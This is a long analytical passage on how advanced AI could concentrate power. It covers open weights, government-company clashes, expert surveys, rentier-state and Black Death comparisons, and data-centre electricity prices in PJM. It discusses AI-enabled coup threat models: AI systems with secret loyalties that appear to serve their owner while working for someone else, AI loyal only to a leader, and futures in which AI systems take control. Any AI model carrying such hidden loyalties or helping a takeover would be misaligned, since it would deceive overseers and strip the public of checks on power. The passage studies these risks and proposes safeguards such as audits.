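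Open weights also don't give everyone the same amount of AI. Someone with 100,000 chips can run about a hundred times as many copies of a model as someone with 1,000, and if AI systems do the work, the number of copies is the size of the workforce. A small company or a poor country could have the same model as Microsoft but run only a tiny fraction as many copies. And a developer that has published every model so far can keep the next one private. Open-weight models therefore protect people well against a monopolist overcharging for ordinary AI services, but much less against an actor with far more hardware or one whose private systems are improving quickly.

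### Do the companies answer to governments?

Segal thinks the largest technology companies are becoming like countries in some ways. They could set technical standards before any regulator does, or cut a weaker state off from models and computing power in a dispute over tax. They also understand their systems better than the officials who are supposed to supervise them do.

But the American government has shown that it can hurt an AI company. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently as a punishment, even though American forces were relying on its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal concludes that nobody has settled whether companies or the state should govern AI in the United States.

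In China, he says, the Communist Party is in command, although companies and the party don't always want the same things. Ten Chinese developers may compete for customers, but for someone worried about domination they may count as a single holder of AI, because the party could direct all ten. The same would be true of American companies if a president could direct them without being stopped by the courts or Congress.

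Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, argues that no major power has combined democratic accountability, public control of strategic infrastructure and competitive technology. The United States relies on a few companies that answer to shareholders. China has dissolved the boundary between public and private. The European Union has ambitious rules but depends on technology it neither designs nor controls. None of the three offers a working model to copy, but three cases can't show that the combination is impossible, and Fortunato himself treats concentration as a political choice.

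### Two or three powers, or dozens?

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios written for RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the military. They vary in how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) summarises them. In The New '90s, centralised development empowers the United States, and everyone else trails behind. In Cold War 2, decentralised development empowers America's rivals, especially China. In The Corked Bottle, several actors develop AGI until a large-scale malfunction leads the world to stop them.

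Whether these futures are good or bad depends on more than the number of developers. In The New '90s, a single leading project appeals to American officials because it is American. They would regard a single leading project in Beijing as a disaster. A reader in Nairobi might see little difference, since Kenya would depend on a foreign power either way. The Corked Bottle also shows that having many developers may be temporary, because one bad accident could persuade governments to end it.

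*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 362 people conducted between April and June 2026. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two scales. One ran from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens, and the other from common, enforced rules to competing national ones. Together the scales give four possible worlds. Respondents agreed only about governance, which more than 80% expected to be fragmented. On capability, 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, and only 10% gave an answer near the middle.

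The average answer would therefore be misleading, because it implies a moderately concentrated world that hardly any respondent expected. It makes more sense to plan for both a world with two or three holders and one with dozens.

The small majority for diffusion also depends on who answered. Among respondents who gave their location, 84% were based in North America, and among those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older. Only 32% of this oldest group expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If these three groups had been weighted equally, 49% would have expected concentration. Jessica Brandt and Segal don't claim that the sample is representative. Most respondents rated themselves as knowing a lot about international relations, but only 39% said the same about the technical side of AI, and the disagreement about diffusion is probably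 technical.

Their answers about what might concentrate or spread AI capability are more useful. More than 60% said that nationalising a leading laboratory would concentrate it, and a similar share said the same of a serious accident. More than 65% said that a major open-source release would spread it, and more than 65% also said this of an alliance of poorer countries to share compute. Forty-three percent said that a binding international treaty would concentrate capability, perhaps because they were thinking of nuclear arms control, which tries to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small.

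More than 70% also thought that a treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent. Many of these experts, then, think the events most likely to produce common rules would also leave fewer actors able to build the technology.

### From governments to individuals

As Stead and Hobbs noted, rulers have always depended on people who could turn on them. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Seva Gunitsky (2026) explains that the most capable general is also the one best placed to overthrow the dictator he serves. Dictators therefore tend to appoint loyal mediocrities, and they govern badly as a result. Gunitsky, writing about an article he published with Bruce Schneier, says AI could help dictators by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

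Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the same change could threaten established democracies. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published their report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. The report considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and describes three risk factors.

Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal only to them. If such systems replaced the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order and the civil servants who might delay it or tell a journalist, leaders would no longer need to persuade anybody. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective.

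AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the law or their owner while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this, especially if AI systems have replaced the employees who might have noticed.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If a few officials or executives had the only systems capable of superhuman planning and persuasion, they could use them to gain influence for some time before any outsider understood what was happening.

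The safeguards are meant to put more people back into the process. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's system would then be much less useful, because whoever put it there would still face the other suppliers' systems.

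A leader might welcome some of these measures for selfish reasons. A president who plans to rely on military AI has to worry that the company that built it, or a foreign intelligence service, secretly controls it. Gunitsky opens with a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about a suspicious king who merges himself with his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When the king falls asleep, his own dreams begin to conspire against him. Even an ambitious ruler who fears betrayal has a reason to pay for audits, though he would prefer auditors who report only to him.

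Subordinates can also foresee being replaced by AI. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials, and that some local governments had switched it off. Officials who can block a monitoring system can presumably also obstruct their own replacement. This may greatly slow the transition, but it protects the public only while those officials still have jobs. A ruler could also start with new agencies and weapons, where there is nobody to replace.

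### A 23% chance of fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 under the username nonplus, and Forethought's newsletter lists Stefan Torges as the author.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would multiply 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23 and get about 8% for this course of events. That figure isn't reassuring, because in some of the excluded futures the AI systems themselves take control.

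Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without such a partner add up to only about 8%. The reason Torges gives is that a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

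These are one person's judgements, with wide ranges around them. He combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, so the model can make his views more consistent but adds no evidence. Small disagreements about the inputs could also change the result a lot. If a route to power needs four things to happen and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the route has about a 6% chance. At 70% each, it has a 24% chance, and nobody has the data to say which is closer. His estimate also isn't independent support for Davidson and colleagues, since Forethought published both pieces.

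The ranking of the routes is more informative than the percentages, because readers can check the argument for it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports Torges to the extent that it shows a government can act against a leading company. Segal's point that companies understand their systems better than regulators do counts against Torges, because a government can't stop what it doesn't notice. Secret loyalties would be especially hard to notice. If they turn out to be easy to build and hard to detect, the figure for company leaders is probably too low.

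His argument also means that governments strong enough to restrain AI companies are a danger themselves. A president who can stop a company from becoming too powerful can offer to leave it alone in return for its help. Laws that only increase the government's power over companies would make the company routes less likely but the joint route more likely. Both kinds of route would become less likely if the laws also let courts, legislators and the public see what the government and companies are doing.

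These routes do not include the gradual loss of influence that people may suffer once nobody needs their labour. That loss could leave a few hundred or a few thousand people in charge without a coup, and an estimate limited to groups smaller than 25 would not include that outcome.

### Is it safer to have many holders or few?

If a small group controlling advanced AI is so dangerous, the obvious remedy is to let more people have it. But every additional holder is another one who could misuse it. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, whether on purpose or by accident, and these chances are independent. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

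1 − 0.99^*n*

If each holder of advanced AI independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 3% with three holders, 26% with 30 and 95% with 300. The danger could grow even faster if later holders were less careful than the first ones, because the most reckless holder matters more than the average one.

The calculation assumes that nobody can contain the damage. If AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, 300 holders could be safer than the formula suggests, because most of them would be protecting themselves and one another. Software security might work this way, since a fix that one company finds can protect everyone who installs it. Defense may be harder against a new pathogen, which can spread before anyone has made a vaccine. The right number of holders therefore probably depends on the capability, and a society could leave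 most uses of AI open to all while tightly restricting a few.

Competition creates a further danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first powerful AI in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams or increasing hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress. This last result seems to count against the published research in Plan A, but the model leaves out the inspectors and agreed speed limit that Plan A relies on to keep that knowledge from turning into a race.

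Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, uses game theory to study the race to AGI. Adding risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to the model can create conditions in which competitors cooperate to stop the technology from spreading. Countries that already have advanced AI would also have a self-interested reason to favor such an agreement, because it would keep everyone else out.

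Adding holders helps most when there are very few. Going from one independent holder to four or five, in different countries and with similar capabilities, means that anyone who tries to dominate the rest has to defeat or win over several strong opponents. Going from 30 to 300 adds little protection of that kind, and in the example above it turns a serious risk of misuse into a near certainty. So if the damage is hard to contain, a handful of holders looks better than either one or hundreds, though they could still collude or race each other.

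The people who can build an AI system may differ from those who can use it and those who can refuse or overrule an order. For example, a country could allow only three companies to train the most powerful models, let millions of people use them with safeguards, and require several independent bodies to approve any military use. Davidson and colleagues' safeguards mostly affect who can use a system and who can refuse an order, so they can spread control without requiring anyone to publish a dangerous model's weights.

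Limiting how many states have nuclear weapons does not limit how few people can decide to use them. Non-proliferation has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, which has probably made the world safer. In the United States, however, the president alone can order a launch, and no other official can legally veto it. An AI treaty that limited development to a few trusted states could leave the same gap, unless it also set how many people within each state had to agree before using the most powerful systems against anyone.

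## Do institutions keep serving people whose labour they no longer need?

Somebody has to enforce a rule that several people must agree before a government uses its most powerful AI. Courts, legislatures and agencies do that job today, and they would also have to collect the taxes or run the fund that gave ordinary people a share of AI's output. For most of history, governments did very little for most of their subjects. One common explanation of why modern governments do more is that they came to need their people's work, taxes and military service, but AI could end that need.

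### The argument in six steps

1. A state needs people to run its economy, pay its taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices.
2. People can refuse, emigrate or rebel, so rulers bargain with them. In return for cooperation, rulers provide things like schools, courts, pensions and the vote.
3. AI and robots learn to do the work, including the work of soldiers, police officers and officials.
4. The state then gets most of its money from the companies that own the machines, so it no longer raises its revenue by keeping people healthy and educated.
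5. Machines also detect unrest and put it down, so people can't easily force the state to look after them.
6. Rulers therefore have little reason to keep their side of the bargain, and over time they let services and political rights decay or take them away.

The historical part of this argument owes a lot to the sociologist Charles Tilly, who described in 1990 how, to fight bigger wars, European rulers had to make concessions to the people who paid for them and fought in them. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage later found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that didn't.

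The history is more certain than the conclusion drawn from it. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Americans kept the vote. A state can evidently stop needing most of its people as soldiers without taking away their vote, at least while it still needs them as workers and taxpayers.

Pensioners are a harder case for the argument that institutions serve people because they need them as workers or soldiers. Most have stopped working and none will fight, yet rich countries on average spend more public money on pensions than on education. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would be in a pensioner's position, but with no workers to support them. Whether institutions kept serving them would then depend on whether votes still count when voters have no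 economic leverage.

### Three versions of the worry

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, offered free meals and laundry because good programmers could leave. Drago and Laine expect governments to stop paying for schools once AI does the work, because educating a child will no longer bring in revenue. Parents would prefer human teachers, but that preference won't keep teachers employed unless somebody funds their jobs. Imas's hope that customers will pay extra for human work has the same problem, because those customers need an income.

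Drago and Laine's "The Intelligence Curse" is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and neglect their people. They expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and because oil, unlike AI, will run out, the state has a reason to develop other industries.

They also borrow an example from ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drones could reverse that change if a few people commanded most of them.

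Elected politicians want to win elections, and a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter pays tax. Drago and Laine sometimes write as if a state were an investor looking for a return, but they accept this point to some extent, because they think a country probably has to be a democracy to escape the intelligence curse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could stop serving people even if no ruler stops caring about them. In this account, people influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because companies need staff and customers, and governments need officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that people underestimate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

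They expect losses in one area to cause losses in the others. Suppose companies replace many of their workers with AI. Households then have less money relative to companies, which can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Governments relax the rules on automation, more companies replace their workers, and the cycle continues. The tobacco industry used its money to influence both law and culture for decades. Culture also loses a safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without any followers.

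Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for unequal ownership, would make citizens depend for their living on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. The payments solve an economic problem by making people rely entirely on politics, just as their political influence is weakening.

Drago and Laine expect a few humans to stay in charge, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even those humans could lose control. A minister who relies on AI to draft a law, explain it and check whether it worked has no independent way of knowing what the government is doing.

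Dean Ball leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, though he says the views in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) are his own. Like Stead and Hobbs, he argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people. If machines enforce the rules and data centres provide the revenue, rulers may no longer need a bargain with society as a whole. People could keep voting and still lose their influence. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights that nobody has the power to defend.

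Ball wants powerful actors to check one another, as the American founders did. Unlike some people who fear concentrated power, he doesn't want to spread it as widely as possible, because a world in which any individual could easily harm millions would also be unacceptable.

A balance among the powerful may still leave everyone else out. In 1215 the English barons forced King John to accept limits on his power in Magna Carta, but unfree peasants gained very little. Ball also wants individuals to have broad access to AI and control over the tools they use. This would help if it gave them something the powerful needed. His essay sets out principles and leaves the mechanisms to later work.

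None of these three accounts depends on a sudden seizure of power, though a public with no leverage would find it harder to resist one.

### States that live on oil

The closest existing test is the rentier state, which gets most of its money from an asset such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work, so it can pay its bills even if most of its citizens produce nothing.

Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had one autocratic ruler from then on. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's small circle kept the money.

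Eibl and Hertog attribute this kind of generosity largely to fear. Sultan Qaboos, for example, took power in Oman in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over. Fear may also explain some public schooling. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education partly to the state's need for skilled workers, but Agustina Paglayan, whose research they cite, found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil conflicts to teach children to obey. So a ruler may look after people he doesn't need if he fears them. Drago and Laine doubt this would last, because AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat of revolt.

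Qatar is another generous monarchy. An opinion article in the Hungarian outlet Mandiner cites it as a country whose citizens live very well although few of them do the productive work. Political competition is limited, and what people receive depends heavily on their legal status. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. The economy couldn't run without them, yet they have far less security than the citizens, whose work it could mostly do without. Being useful to a state is therefore not enough to secure good treatment, and not always necessary. But Qatar can afford to be generous to its citizens because they are few and its gas income is enormous.

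Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and working courts, when oil companies found a large North Sea field in 1969. By 2025 its oil fund held more than $300,000 per person, and the country remained one of the most democratic in the world. Norway is the best evidence that good institutions can control a large income that doesn't come from workers. However, Drago and Laine put oil at only about 30% of the state's revenue. Norwegians still pay for most of their government and do most of the country's work, so their leaders have always had a reason to bargain with them.

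In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries which relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and some other factors. He suggested three reasons. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens the demand for representation. It also pays for security forces, and it lets a country grow rich without the educated industrial workforce that has demanded rights elsewhere.

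In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that relying on oil makes countries less democratic. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark is a poor way to test this, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Haber and Menaldo instead used data going back to 1800 to check whether individual countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in some of their tests, higher resource income was associated with more democracy.

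Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined these data in 2014 and found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit. Governments later nationalised their oil industries and kept the money.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil wealth does most harm when it goes directly to a government that nobody can remove. This is a problem for proposals that the state own AI companies or tax them heavily, because the policy that gives the public an income also frees the government from depending on the public. Whether a country is democratic before the wealth arrives seems to matter a lot. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. On that evidence, the United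 States would be in a better position than a new democracy, and a Chinese government that lived on AI income would have less reason than now to share power.

Oil is an imperfect stand-in for AI. Two differences make AI look more dangerous: even the worst-run petrostate still needs human guards, who can turn on the president, and its economy is usually too small to affect how other countries treat their people. But most petrostates were poor and already badly governed when the money arrived, while many of the countries likely to grow rich from AI are neither poor nor badly governed.

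### When workers became scarce

The Black Death offers a test of the opposite case, in which rulers need workers more. It reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of the population within a few years, which made the surviving workers much more valuable. If rulers treat people well because they need them, peasants should have gained everywhere.

Peasants in England gained, though their lords resisted. Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages at their old level and to stop workers from leaving their masters. Many employers broke the law because they needed workers. The king's forces crushed a large peasant revolt in 1381, but serfdom kept weakening, and by 1500 it had almost disappeared.

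In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually responded to the labour shortage with force. Peasants in Mecklenburg, in what is now north-eastern Germany, owed their lords a few days of unpaid work a year in 1500 and three days a week by 1600.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this contrast in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) to explain what they call a critical juncture, a large shock that can push similar societies in very different directions. The plague greatly widened what had been small differences between east and west. Eastern lords had been somewhat better organised and had held larger estates, and eastern towns, where a runaway serf might find work, had been weaker.

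The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1970 why scarcity could make things worse for workers. When land is plentiful and workers are few, landowners who compete for labour have to pay a lot for it, so they have a strong reason to stop workers from leaving. In eastern Europe, people lost their freedom because their work was valuable.

The plague therefore counts against the simple claim that a state serves the people it needs. It supports the narrower claim that being needed gives people bargaining power if they can also refuse to work. AI would remove the motive for forced labour, which is a benefit, but it would also make refusing to work pointless. The comparison has limits. The growing grain trade with the west also encouraged eastern serfdom, and serfdom hardened over more than a century, whereas institutions may have much less time to adjust to AI.

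### Sixty years of slow wages

During the Industrial Revolution, new machines replaced many skilled workers while other industries grew. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, and that real wages rose by only 12%. Allen calls the period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's factory workers in the 1840s.

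From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the full 120 years, output per worker therefore grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so workers recovered most of the ground. But the pause lasted longer than a working life, and most of the people who lived through it never saw the recovery. (Gregory Clark, using different data on prices and pay, finds faster wage growth before 1840.)

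Allen's explanation is mainly economic. The new industries needed a lot of capital, so profits rose, and the owners reinvested them. Once enough factories and railways existed, workers became more productive and employers had to pay them more.

Politics may have mattered less at first in Victorian Britain. Many working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884, by which time wages had been rising for decades. Wages rose partly because the factories still needed workers. People who cite the British case to show that workers eventually share in the gains from technology are relying on that need, which full automation would remove.

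### Could institutions outlast the need for workers?

Institutions often outlast the conditions that produced them. Judges follow precedents, officials follow procedures, and voters punish politicians who threaten their pensions. A government with plenty of money may also find it easier to keep paying people than to face opposition to cuts. An AI boom could make a basic income cheap relative to output, so a rival country that abandoned its people would gain little advantage from the savings.

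Institutions can protect people in this way only if the officials who carry out the state's orders obey the law even when a leader doesn't. Human officials do this imperfectly. AI officials could do it too, if their designers built them to follow the law and outsiders could verify that.

An institution can also survive in name but lose the power it needs to serve people. The British monarchy has outlasted the conditions that once made kings powerful, but the king now signs whatever Parliament passes. Elections could last in the same way, as they do in the United States that Hadshar imagines. A rich government can easily afford to pay people, but it has to give up some control to share decisions with them. If institutions do decay, people may well lose their influence over decisions long before they lose their income.

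Another objection is that voters can see the danger coming. They still have jobs, taxes and strikes to bargain with, and could use this leverage to get constitutional protection for their income and political rights. Norway's experience supports acting early, since its institutions were in place before the oil money arrived.

Early action requires voters to notice the problem while they still have leverage, agree on what to do, and pass rules that later governments can't easily undo. The timing is difficult because workers in Korinek and Suh's model would get little warning from their wages before they lost their bargaining power. Politicians are also busy with emergencies, and a slow loss of influence has no deadline that forces anyone to deal with it. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes a wave of serious software vulnerabilities found by AI systems, and expects governments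 to make much of their AI policy amid one urgent problem after another.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks that accounts of gradual decline leave out people's reactions. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the situation worse. He predicts that people who expect to lose their jobs will organise, and that others whose living depends on AI will organise against them. He expects conflict, reversals and sudden changes of direction instead of a steady decline.

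Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. A sound bank can fail in a similar way, when its customers believe it will fail and all withdraw their money.

He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of job protection and social security, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI, and the United States leaves much more to companies. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition pushes all three towards replacing people. That pressure is strong in military matters, but a country could probably keep human judges or generous pensions without falling far behind.

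Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He uses them to show that disruptive technology provokes resistance, but admits that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

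The Swing Riots may have achieved more, though indirectly. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The 1832 reform gave the vote to many middle-class men but to almost none of the rioters.

Conflict makes a smooth decline less likely, but either side could win. Jedlička's objection is reassuring only if people resist while governments still depend on human police and companies on human staff. A later revolt might only give frightened leaders a reason to automate their security forces faster. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than farm labourers could. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, partly because the studios still needed their scripts.

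## What does the supply of energy decide?

AI companies need electricity to run their systems, so whoever controls the supply may have some leverage over them, as striking screenwriters had over the studios.

The supply of energy limits how much AI systems and robots can produce. When energy is scarce, the people who own the supply earn extra money. Energy also gives governments a physical place to intervene, because a large data centre needs power lines or gas turbines, which are hard to hide.

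### How much power could AI use?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published four scenarios for data centres' electricity use in April 2025. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Case | Use in 2035 | Share of world electricity | Main assumptions |
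|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 1,200 TWh | about 3% | Server sales follow the industry's near-term projections, allowing for shortages |
| Lift-Off | over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% | People adopt AI faster, supply chains cope better, and data centres are more flexible about where and how they run |
| High Efficiency | about 970 TWh | 2.6% | Demand for AI matches the Base Case, but software and hardware waste less energy |
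| Headwinds | about 700 TWh | under 2% | People adopt AI more slowly, and local bottlenecks delay construction |

Even in the Lift-Off scenario, more than 95% of the world's electricity goes to uses other than data centres. In 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* kept the central projection almost unchanged, at 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The agency's latest World Energy Outlook projects 1,000 TWh in 2030. The agency now thinks shortages make very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but it sees a chance of higher demand afterwards. The shortages include grid connections, memory chips and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). So for the next few years, the limit is mostly how fast people can build things. A data centre takes two or three years to build, and the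 power stations and lines to supply it usually take longer.

Companies can also get more AI out of the same electricity. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If data centres doubled their electricity use while each task took a tenth of the energy, they could do 20 times as many tasks. But users have started using AI for tasks such as making videos or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

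None of the four cases describes transformative AI. The IEA estimates that extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% by 2035, because it expects that growth mainly in knowledge-based services in rich countries. Robots that mined copper and built houses would need much more energy. A billion robots drawing half a kilowatt each around the clock would use about 4,400 TWh a year, or 16% of the electricity the world used in 2025, not counting the energy needed to make steel and cement. A shortage of energy probably won't stop AI from taking over office work, but it could delay the material abundance that Frase and Brain imagined.

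### Who gains when power is scarce?

Suppose an AI chip draws 1 kilowatt, earns $3 an hour from customers and costs $2 an hour to own. The $2 covers the building, a normal return for the investor and the chip's purchase price spread over its life. That leaves $1 an hour for electricity, so the owner can pay up to $1 per kilowatt-hour and the investment is still worthwhile.

Households pay far less than that. PECO, the utility that serves Philadelphia, charges about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour for energy alone from December 2026. PhillyVoice's *Some PECO electric bills could increase on Dec. 1* (2026) reports that the latest increase adds $8.91, or 5.36%, to a monthly bill for 700 kilowatt-hours. That implies a full price, including delivery, of about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip's owner could afford to pay four times that.

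If electricity costs 10 cents, the example leaves a surplus of 90 cents an hour. Who gets it depends on what is scarce:

- If power is short, data centres bid against one another until the price approaches $1. The owners of power stations take the surplus, and other customers in the same market face the higher price. On one gigawatt of supply, enough for a million of these chips, the surplus comes to about $7.9 billion a year.
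- If power is plentiful and chips are short, chip makers can raise their prices until a chip costs $2.90 an hour to own.
- If both are plentiful, AI companies build more data centres and compete for customers, and the price of an hour's work falls from $3 towards $2.10. A company with a model that nobody else could match would keep the surplus for itself.

The $1 limit applies to somebody deciding whether to buy a chip. Once the owner has bought it, most of the $2 can't be recovered, so the owner would rather pay up to $3 for electricity than switch the chip off. Owners of existing data centres will therefore keep buying power at prices that would put off anyone planning a new one.

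Real prices occasionally get this high. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC. In October 2026, the spot price at one of its trading hubs reached $1,021 per megawatt-hour, or just over $1 per kilowatt-hour. UA.News' *Electricity prices in the PJM grid exceeded $1,000 per MWh* attributes this mainly to limited supply. Owners had taken about 62 gigawatts of generating capacity offline for maintenance during unusual heat, and demand was only about two-thirds of the record.

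Regulators can cap prices to stop power companies from taking the surplus, but a cap doesn't create more electricity. If the price stays at 10 cents while data centres would pay $1, they will ask for more power than exists, so somebody has to ration it. The surplus then goes to whoever already has a grid connection. That gives developers a reason to join the queue for connections early, even for projects they may never build.

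### Do other customers pay more?

PJM's territory includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. To make sure it has enough power on the days when supply is tightest, PJM holds capacity auctions, through which it pays power station owners to keep their stations available in a future year. In the July 2026 auction, the price reached the legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day, but the capacity secured was still 6,831 megawatts below PJM's reliability standard (PJM, 2026).

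At that price, the capacity PJM bought was worth $16.4 billion. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of this to data centres, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. Phillips points out in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that the $6.3 billion was preliminary. Customers whose suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the auction price.

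Phillips cites PJM's simulation, which found that without the cap the price would have been about $555 and the total $29.7 billion. So the cap kept about $13.3 billion from plant owners. But only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades won contracts, which does little to end the shortage.

Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. In the first half of 2026, a megawatt-hour in PJM cost $114.50 wholesale, up from $76.16 a year earlier, according to *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, calculates that including data centres in the capacity market accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50. If suppliers passed all of that on, a household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay almost $8 more each month.

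Most of the increase came from the price of energy, which rose partly because fuel cost more and transmission lines were congested. The $11.11 leaves out any effect that data centres had on those costs, so the full effect of data centres could be larger. Some of the $11.11 also comes from data centres that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November the market monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast.

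Data centres can raise electricity bills in other states. Maryland has few data centres, but its official ratepayer advocate estimates that PJM's rules will add about $1.6 billion to customers' bills over ten years for transmission lines that data centres elsewhere require. PJM also proposed an emergency purchase of new capacity, which the advocate estimated would cost households up to $10.63 a month in one part of Maryland and up to 39 cents in another. PJM has since changed the proposal, so the actual monthly cost may differ.

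Other research finds that growing demand can lower prices. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so more customers can share it. A 2024 study for Virginia's legislature found that data centres were then paying their share of costs, but estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

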